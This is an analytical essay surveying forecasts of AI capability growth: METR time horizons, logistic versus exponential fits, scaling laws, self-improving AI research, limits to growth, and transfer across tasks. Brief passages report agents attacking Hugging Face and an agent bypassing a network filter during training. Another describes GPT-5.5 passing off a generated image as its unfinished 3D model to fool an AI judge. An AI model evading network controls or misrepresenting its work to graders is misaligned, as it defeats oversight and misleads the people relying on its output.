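METR had already measured a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, which was above the ceiling, although the error bars extended well below it. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours on METR's newer suite. That suite gives longer horizons, by a factor of about 1.6 for GPT-5, so the equivalent ceiling would be five to six hours. Opus 4.6 scored about twice that, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 16 hours or more, almost three times the ceiling. METR's largest correction lowers Opus 4.6 to 5 hours 20 minutes, which would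 be just under the ceiling. The same proportional cut would lower Mythos Preview to about seven hours, still above it.

These results refute the curve with an inflection in June 2025. They are still consistent with S-shaped growth, because a logistic curve with a ceiling of a thousand hours would pass close to all the same points. They also don't support METR's original doubling time of seven months. At that rate, starting from GPT-5's horizon, leading models would have reached about six and a half hours by February 2026, roughly half of what METR measured for Opus 4.6.

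Even people who expected rapid progress underestimated it. In March 2026 a METR staff member wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that, after February's results, it no longer seemed very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. The staff member's new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours by then.

### Stacked S-curves

The more interesting part of the paper by Ge and colleagues is an explanation of how a series of S-curves can look like an exponential. They separate a language model's basic ability from its ability to reason, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. Each ability follows its own logistic curve, and the two multiply:

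horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each ability contributes. The two abilities multiply because reasoning is of little use without a strong base model, and a strong base model gains a lot from reasoning. In the fitted version, the inflection point falls in November 2024 for basic ability and in June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until July 2026 and then flattens.

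They also prove a theorem about the product of any number of logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. With five curves, all five grow exponentially at first, so the product grows five times as fast as any one of them. After the first curve passes its inflection point, the product grows about four times as fast, then three times after the second, and so on. After the last inflection point, the product is always at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can at most quadruple.

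With a fixed number of curves, growth therefore slows a little at each inflection. The doubling time before the last inflection is about five times as long as at the start. The slowdown is gradual enough that a stretch of the growth can look exponential, especially in noisy data. The doubling time stays constant only if a new curve starts growing whenever an old one levels off.

The airspeed record grew in this way for a time. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes three or four generations of engine, beginning with propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each type until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The record stopped at about 3500 kilometres per hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

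On this view, anyone who extends METR's trend is assuming that breakthroughs as large as reasoning will keep coming. Ge and colleagues leave experts in the field to judge whether such breakthroughs will continue.

The horizon's doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four. The theorem predicts that it should rise if a fixed set of curves is leveling off, so the recent data do not look like that case. But the doubling time would also fall if reasoning were a new and unusually steep curve, as has been suggested, and a steep curve can level off quickly.

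How long growth lasts also depends on the number of curves behind it. Ge and colleagues use two, and they acknowledge that each could be split into training data, algorithms, model design and other parts. If progress comes from dozens of small improvements, the end of any one makes little difference, and the total can keep growing as long as researchers find new ones at the same rate. If it comes from two large improvements, growth over the next few years depends on whether there is a third.

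### Whether growth has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares curves by how well they predict data they were not fitted to. This is a stricter test than fitting past data, since a curve with enough adjustable numbers can pass close to any set of points. Epoch used four measures of capability: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

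Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, which for METR's data means an exponentially growing time horizon. Another had separate straight lines for reasoning models and for other models, and a third allowed one break in the line. The other five curved upwards, the most extreme being a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date.

The researchers fitted each curve to only the earliest models, checked its predictions for later ones, then added one more data point and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. For METR's horizons, the first round used models released up to January 2024.

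Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up. On these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best overall. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several upward-bending curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate.

WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted its results best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch thinks developers may not have trained their models for such conditions. The data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

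The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Epoch's test is good evidence that growth did not slow when reasoning models arrived. It is weaker evidence against a ceiling, because none of the eight curves includes a ceiling. The best fit, a faster straight line after 2024, is also what a new S-curve would look like in its early years. Ge and colleagues agree with Epoch that reasoning drove the recent gains, but a test on past data cannot show how long those gains will last.

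Growth could also slow but remain exponential, with a longer doubling time. The post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that the slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computation.

### Curves that fit equally well

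Curves that imply very different futures can fit the existing data about equally well. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's results with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each unknown instead of a single best estimate. It rates AI models and tasks together, as Epoch's index does, and lets ability follow one of four curves over time: a straight line, which again means exponential growth in the time horizon; a quadratic curve, which bends upwards; a power law, which can bend either way; or a saturating curve, which levels off.

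All four were about equally good at predicting results left out of the fit. Their average forecasts for a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, a length that some forecasts associate with fully automated coding, were very different:

| Growth in ability | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
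| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Assuming exponential growth, Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1 months. That range is wide enough to include the small slowdown expected if growth were logistic and had reached a tenth of its ceiling. The true uncertainty is larger, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact. The fitted power law is steeper than exponential, but this is little evidence against a ceiling, because the saturating curve fits just as well.

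METR staff replied that their data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that the longer record should favour an exponential or slightly faster-than-exponential curve. When Moss added the older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well. The longer record has a visible kink roughly where the newer data begin, and no single smooth curve follows it well.

Later results have at least ruled out some of the steepest forecasts. In August 2025, tdko pointed out that the faster-than-exponential curve in the scenario *AI 2027* reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. In February 2026, Opus 4.6's was still a little over an hour. Within about a year, METR's measurements contradicted one curve that flattened too early and another that rose too steeply. An exponential has done better than either, but only after analysts saw the newer data and shortened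 its doubling time.

A change in the trend would be hard to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how much harder METR's tasks become for AI as the time they take people increases. Each doubling of human time adds about the same difficulty over most of the range, but difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results left out of the fit better than a close variant of METR's method did on all 12 of their measures.

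Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential rise. They estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into hours, and their estimates match the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The flat stretch therefore has little effect on the overall trend.

The uneven relationship between task length and difficulty could matter more in future, because nobody knows how difficulty rises for tasks of several weeks or months. If there is another range of lengths over which difficulty barely rises, horizons will jump when models reach it, even if the models are improving at their usual pace. Where difficulty rises steeply, horizons will seem to stall. A bend in METR's graph would then reflect the tasks and not a change in AI progress. Comparing horizons with directly estimated ability, as Nguyen and Fithian do, would help distinguish these two causes.

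### How long the trend might last

Sceptics often answer AI forecasts by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander agrees but replies that this doesn't establish when growth will slow. He lists forecasters who expected a trend to level off long before it did, including solar power forecasters and those at the United Nations who kept predicting that falling birth rates would stabilise. He ranks Ge and colleagues first on this list. These failures show that knowing a curve must flatten is not enough to predict when it will, though they don't show how often such forecasts succeed.

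Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will level off is to understand what drives it. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can predict roughly when cases will level off. For someone who knows nothing about the causes, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. If all one knows about a geyser is that it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, but it is quite likely if the last eruption was ten minutes ago.

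The law gives actual probabilities if the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's lifetime. Call the trend's age a, and the share of its lifetime that has passed u. The whole lifetime is then a/u. The trend ends within the next x years if a/u is less than a + x, which means that u is greater than a/(a + x). Since u is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the probability is

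P(ends within x years) = 1 − a/(a + x) = x/(a + x)

Alexander starts the trend in 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or about 22%. The chance rises to 50% within seven years and 75% within 21 years. "About as long again" refers to the median remaining lifetime, since the average under this formula is infinite.

The law's estimate depends on when the trend began. In Alexander's version, a trend's age is counted from its last change of shape. Epoch AI found such a change around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, so the current, faster trend is only about two years old. The law then gives a 2/(2 + 2), or 50%, chance that it ends within another two years. This includes the chance that growth speeds up again, so it is not the probability of a plateau. Applying the law to AI therefore requires specifying whether the trend is exponential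 growth of any kind since 2019 or growth at the current doubling time.

The law is reasonable only when nothing is known about how far a trend is through its lifetime. Nobody would expect an eighty-year-old to live another eighty years, because people know how long humans live. The trend also has to be observed at a more or less random moment. METR's graph doesn't meet this condition, because METR drew it, and others began to argue about it, after AI had made striking progress.

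Sandberg and colleagues urge caution with a similar rule and add a problem specific to S-curves. Most of an S-curve's data lie near the bottom or the top, so the present is least likely to be halfway up, although a naive fit tends to put it there.

Alexander offers the law only as a default for people who treat AI as a black box. He wants sceptics either to accept it or to explain how their own model of AI progress leads to an earlier end. But much about AI progress is known, including what data centres cost and how quickly companies are building them. He reports that forecasters who study these causes expect that scaling could continue at its current rate for another few years. The main unknown is how long researchers will keep finding new methods when old ones run out. A rule based on ignorance is more defensible for that question than for the supply of chips.

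## What drives the growth

No single AI model learns at exponential speed, though some writers credit AI with doing so. A model improves fastest at the start of its training, and each further gain takes more computation than the last. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord takes an example from a chart that OpenAI published for its o1 model. As OpenAI trained the model to reason, its score on AIME, a mathematics contest for top school students, rose from about 33% to 66% while the computation increased a hundredfold. Each tenfold increase added about the same number of points, so the last 90% of the computation added only about as many points as the 9% before it.

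The fast growth happens between generations of models, because developers give each new generation more computation and better methods. A trained model is also a file of numbers, so a company can train it once and run as many copies as its chips allow. Companies can also use distillation, which trains a smaller, cheaper model to imitate the step-by-step answers of a stronger one.

### The scaling law

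A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to the computation, data and size that went into its training. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that the error falls as a power of the computation:

error = k × C^(−0.05)

Here C is the computation and k is a constant. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord calculates that with such a small exponent, developers have to multiply the computation by 2^(1/0.05), which is 2^20, or about a million, to halve the error. Ten times the computation lowers the error by only 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is 0.89. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-2, and GPT-4 took about 70 times as much as GPT-3, so under this law each step cut the error by about a fifth.

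Even this is slightly optimistic, because the formula implies that all the error can be removed. Nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly, so some error always remains. If the power law applies only to the reducible part, a million times the computation halves that part, so the total error falls by less than half. In the later Chinchilla study (2022), the total error fell more slowly than a power law predicts.

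The law allows steady progress if the computation itself grows exponentially. If it grows by a factor g every year, then after t years

error = (starting error) × g^(−0.05t)

and the error falls by the same percentage every year. Ord cites estimates by Epoch AI that training computation was growing fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the computation needed to a third. Together these are worth 12 times as much computation each year, which would lower the error by about 12% annually.

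Epoch's capabilities index shows a similar pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch's data to estimate that the index rises by 6.5 points each time computation grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 15 points for every tenfold increase. A twelvefold increase each year would add about 16 points a year, close to the recent gain of 14. The match is partly luck, because the same inputs would also imply 16 points a year before 2024, when the index rose more slowly. But the calculation shows how inputs that multiply every year can produce a straight line on the index.

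### How fast the inputs are growing

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, collected estimates for the main inputs.

| Input | Estimated growth | Weakness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in training runs | 4–5 times a year since 2010 | Few data since 2024 |
| Total capacity of AI chips | 3.3 times a year | Covers chips for every use |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2–3 times a year, 2022–2025 | Not all of them are researchers |
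| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.5–10 times a year | Depends on the method and the size of model |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | About 3 times a year | Investors pay for most of the spending |

Developers use most of their research computation for experiments and other training rather than for the final training runs of the models they release. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computation for final training runs. Growth in computation therefore also supports the search for better methods.

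Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary the most. If efficiency triples, a given level of capability takes a third as much computation. Training a model to the level of GPT-2 took about 700 times less computation in 2026 than in 2019, or about 2.5 times less each year. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency tripled each year for the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But Ho's 2026 estimate for all stages together was a tenfold improvement each year.

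The lowest estimate comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Developers would have gained the remaining factor of about 2.6, or 9% a year over 11 years, at any scale.

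If Gundlach and colleagues are right, many improvements in algorithms help only because companies keep building larger models, so much of that progress would also stall if computing power stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation. Researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because companies were scaling up, and with a fixed supply of chips, they might look for other methods and find them.

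Whitfill and colleagues attribute 46% of the growth in time horizons (plausible range 31% to 71%) to better algorithms and the rest to more computation. At 46%, if computation stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, growth would still be exponential, but a four-month doubling time would lengthen to almost nine months. If the algorithmic gains depend on scale, the slowdown would be worse.

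### Ord's case for a slowdown

Reasoning models gave developers two more ways to use computation. They can do more reinforcement learning or let the finished model think for longer when someone uses it. Ord finds that on AIME and similar tests, raising a model's score from 20% to 80% typically takes 100 times as much computation at run time, or about 10,000 times as much in reinforcement learning.

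Expanding reinforcement learning was cheap at first because companies had been doing so little of it. If it costs 1% as much as the main stage of training, increasing it tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of the main stage, or by 9%. Once it costs as much as the main stage, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5 times. A chart from xAI suggested that the two costs were equal for its Grok 4 in July 2025.

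Ord estimated that companies had increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold by November 2025 while at most doubling their training costs. The next millionfold increase would multiply those costs by a million. He expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before this cheap growth ended.

Developers would then have to rely more on computation at run time, which costs money with every use, whereas a company can spread the one-off cost of training over all its users. Anthropic's first reasoning model produced about 30 times as much text as its predecessor to get the full benefit of reasoning, which makes each answer far more expensive.

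In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027 rather than in 2026, but he did not predict a halt. He guessed that extra computation would matter about half as much to progress as it had since 2020, and said that new methods might take over as old ones run out. He also thought METR's time horizons might keep rising because they take little account of cost.

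Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord, agreeing that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer thinking but arguing that the extra cost soon falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Because its tokens cost more, the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, which is equivalent to fivefold a year. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of any given capability falls five- to tenfold a year.

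Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000. Ord inferred it from a few points on one company's charts, and the company had removed the numbers from the computation axis of its original chart. In a study that used much less computation, a better reinforcement learning method more than doubled the gain from each tenfold increase. OpenAI had little reason to look for such improvements while reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs.

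Epoch's point about costs is a good answer to the worry that advanced AI will stay expensive, but a weaker answer to the worry that progress will slow, because cheaper access to last year's best results does not cover the cost of achieving next year's. Epoch also concedes that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small models that make those results cheap. The index and the time horizons kept rising in 2026, but this does not settle whether progress will slow, because Ord had expected only a little slowing by then.

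### AI that does AI research

AI can also help improve itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's work has changed. Until 2023, its staff wrote code themselves. They then began to copy short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit whole files.

Developers have published several measures of how much of their work AI does, and each has a weakness. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent. Each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But more lines do not necessarily mean more research, particularly when an agent can produce them easily.

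At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. This shows that researchers use the agents heavily, but it doesn't show how much they get for the money.

Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, but an earlier controlled study by METR, in early 2025, found that AI slowed experienced programmers down.

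Anthropic has also sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and had its own models rate how far AI has automated each. It reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Tadepalli points out that Anthropic has not published the task list or the individual ratings.

Agents have done less well at improving a process that people have already refined. METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. People needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version. The Decoder reports that AI agents have so far made only small contributions.

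Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Once the robot has picked the fruit within its reach, adding more robots of the same height helps little. A more capable model is like a taller robot, so progress depends on how quickly models improve as well as on how many agents there are.

### When each round exceeds the last

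Cunningham and colleagues work out when this feedback could keep AI progress accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (response of research to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, allowing for good ideas getting harder to find. More efficient algorithms produce better models, which speed up research and so lead to further improvements. The product is the percentage improvement that one round of this loop yields from an initial 1% improvement. If it is more than 1%, each round's improvement is larger than the last. If it is less than 1%, the feedback still speeds up research, but each improvement is smaller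 than the last and the acceleration fades.

The group puts the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5 in units based on Epoch's index. The remaining term, which is the gain in AI research productivity from each extra point on the index, therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to bring a gain of that size.

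The actual productivity gain seems to have been smaller than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to programmers was not clearly above zero. Even if Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive since then, the gain would be about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

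The response to each point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If productivity doubled over the last four points, accounting for half of the growth, each of those points raised it by 19%. The researchers think the response has been increasing, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold also depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and research effort threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research effort has probably also grown faster lately, which raises the threshold again. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calculation very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

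The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic does not establish that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because chips and staff were also increasing. A self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without those increases.

### Whether partial automation is enough

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would certainly follow. The *AI 2027* forecast also depends on full automation of AI research, but the condition above does not require full automation. Even with machines doing all the research, progress could keep slowing if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. AI that does only part of the research could, in principle, make progress accelerate.

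In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every research task, and the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. Growth depends on capability and efficiency both improving fast enough. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computation produces on those tasks.

If only efficiency improves, AI completes its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to humans still hold up the work. Improving only capability spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of automated researchers that the same chips can support.

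He calculates a return for each, which has to be greater than 1. The return on efficiency is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5 times a year and staff about 2.4 times, so in logarithms the return is

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of research therefore makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than it needs to sustain the next doubling.

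For capability, Tadepalli combines the growth of METR's time horizons with the lengths of METR's tasks. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If people still did half of the work, one doubling would reduce their share to 20%, and a second would reduce it to 8%. The return comes to 3.45, which is above 1. But the 60% estimate is based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. When he includes tasks longer than one hour, the estimate falls to about 30%.

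Both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations, which drew their inputs from the range of published estimates. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too weak to support such an estimate. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

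The model leaves out the computation that experiments need. This is a serious omission, because experiments used most of OpenAI's research computation in 2024. Tadepalli gives an alternative growth rate for research inputs, 1.15, that includes this computation. At that rate, the return on efficiency falls to 0.8 and the condition fails. The model could also underestimate growth, because it does not separately account for an AI that chooses research directions better than any human.

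So partial automation can meet the condition in theory, but nobody has shown that it does now. A real acceleration might also be brief. If a piece of software already runs at half its maximum possible speed, even a perfect automated researcher can only double that speed. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely on tasks that are easy to check than across all the abilities that matter to the economy.

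### What could end the growth

Chips are a limit because the computation used in training runs has grown by a factor of 4–5 a year, while the total supply of computing power has grown by a factor of 3.3. This can continue only if the largest runs last longer or use a rising share of the world's chips. If reinforcement learning scales as badly as Ord thinks, it would need a million times the total computation used to train Grok 4 to match the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He calculates that this would require five new data centres for every chip in the data centre xAI used, and five years of the world's electricity.

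Power and money also limit more realistic plans. If chip capacity grows 3.3 times a year and each dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation as the year before, spending has to grow about 2.5 times a year, or roughly a hundredfold in five years. An industry that spent a few hundred billion dollars a year would then spend tens of trillions, a large part of the world economy. Revenue growth can pay for some of this, but investors have been covering most of the costs because of what they expect AI to earn later.

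Local opposition can stop construction sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite reporting by The Economist that such opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion.

Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of data will slow progress. Ord expects the main stage of training to run short of high-quality text. Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as through better filtering, which helps only once. But Ho and colleagues found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, so a shortage might not hold them back. Reinforcement learning also depends less on existing text. It needs practice tasks with answers that a computer can check, and AI may be able to help create those tasks.

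Developers can also deliberately pause training. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, Axios, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent bypassed a network filter during training, OpenAI announced a wider pause in the training, testing and tool use of its most capable models (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, Press Trust of India, 2026).

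With a doubling time of four months, a two-week pause delays growth by about an eighth of a doubling, which is too little to see in METR's data. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has appeared since, so the wider pause probably did not last long either. When only one company pauses, its competitors can continue. To change the trend, a pause would have to last much longer or include all the leading developers.

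## Whether progress carries over from one kind of task to another

Much of the progress in reasoning models has come from reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI found the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Most paid work can't be checked this way. Progress on software tasks is therefore a rough guide to the rest of the economy only if practice at programming also makes a model better at other work, such as drawing up building plans or running a shop.

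### How a checkable reward trains a model

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at competition mathematics. The model attempts a problem 16 times, and a program gives each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Group relative policy optimisation, a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, then compares each attempt with the others. In simplified form,

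advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to identify which steps helped. Over many thousands of problems, useful habits such as double-checking a result become more common because they occur more often in right attempts.

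If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need many problems that the model sometimes solves, and a way to grade answers that is cheap, quick and hard to cheat. Programming and mathematics provide both.

A plan for opening a shop gets almost no useful feedback. The owner finds out only after a year or two whether the plan was good, luck affects the result, and nobody can open the same shop 16 times to compare. Feedback on a logo or an essay comes sooner, but it comes from people, who are slow and expensive and often disagree.

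Developers can use another AI model as the judge. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to do this for freelance work. The researchers tuned an AI judge until it accepted about 3% of older models' work, about the same share as human reviewers had. When they gave it work from two newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, whereas people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%.

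In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude, untextured 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not show that model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI models are still poor at operating 3D software. An AI model trained to satisfy an AI judge would probably learn more tricks like this.

The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, which is somewhat encouraging because the advantage formula only requires a ranking of the attempts. But ranking models over hundreds of projects is much easier than ranking 16 attempts at one project.

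Better checking would not remove every obstacle. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) presents a simplified model of work with AI that separates how easily a computer can check a task from how many of the task's decisions are novel, meaning that the AI cannot predict what the person wants. For example, a test can show that a program works but not whether the firm needed it. The model is an argument from assumptions and does not measure how much work is novel in this sense.

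### A common factor

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The curves behind Epoch's capabilities index account for about 86% of the variation in benchmark scores, though part of that is because some benchmarks are harder than others. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) looked for the main ways in which models differ and found that a single factor explained roughly 80% of the variation. Psychologists find a similar common factor in people's scores on different mental tests.

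A common factor in models' scores does not prove that learning one task helps with another. New models are trained with more computation, more data and more kinds of practice than old ones, so their scores on different tasks would rise together even if developers had to train every skill separately, just as a pupil who takes ten courses improves in ten subjects. Improvement on a task the model had not practised would be direct evidence of transfer, but developers rarely publish what their models practise.

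There is better evidence that progress is broad, at least for written work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 tasks based on the US Department of Labor's job descriptions. They mostly found "rising tides", or steady improvement over many tasks at once, and little sign of "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly masters a narrow set of tasks. The study covers only text tasks that a language model can attempt, so it leaves open whether the same improvement extends to work such as 3D design or plumbing.

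Anthropic's upgrade from Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in November 2026 shows both the common factor and its limits. The scores below are the company's own, as reported in DoNews' *话痨”Fable 5.2*. The last column converts each gain to the logistic scale that Epoch's index uses, with α = 1, because a gain of a few points represents a larger improvement near the top of a test.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Gain on logistic scale |
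|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling a simulated robot (RoboDojo) | 27.6% | 64.9% | 1.58 |
| Reading charts | 44.8% | 73.4% | 1.22 |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 41.3% | 1.17 |
| Programming (FrontierCode 2.0) | 32.4% | 49.1% | 0.70 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 83.5% | 89.3% | 0.50 |
| Expert-level questions, with tools (HLE) | 65.6% | 74.2% | 0.41 |
| Office work (AA-Briefcase) | 61.5% | 66.1% | 0.20 |

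Every score rose, but the largest gain was about eight times the smallest. The exact ratio means little, because tests differ in how sharply they separate models and companies choose which results to publish. Still, the gain in programming was a poor predictor of the gains in robot control and office work.

Different companies' models also lead in different fields. In the October 2026 rankings by Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in restructuring code and in computational drug discovery. Meta's Muse models led in finance, law and crisis support.

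### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built, tests models on complete jobs. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it has 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, including architectural plans, animations and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A model gets the client's brief and files, and three reviewers compare its work with the professional's. The project counts as automated if most of the reviewers think a reasonable client would accept the model's work as at least as good as the professional's.

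| Date | Best model | Projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November result comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The best score grew about 16-fold in 13 months, doubling roughly every three months. It can double only once more before it nears 100%.

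Some of the early growth came from more generous test conditions. The first models had a budget of $30 per project. By July, most models had $50 and Fable 5 had $150. By then, a second AI agent also criticised each draft so that the first agent could revise it.

The sudden jump from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 may reflect a fairly modest improvement. If a project has E steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, it gets the whole project right with probability p^E. With 100 steps, a success rate of 17.9% requires 98.3% reliability per step, and 41.3% requires 99.1%, so roughly halving the rate of mistakes would be enough. Real mistakes are not independent and many can be corrected later, but the calculation shows why scores on whole projects can stay low for years and then rise quickly.

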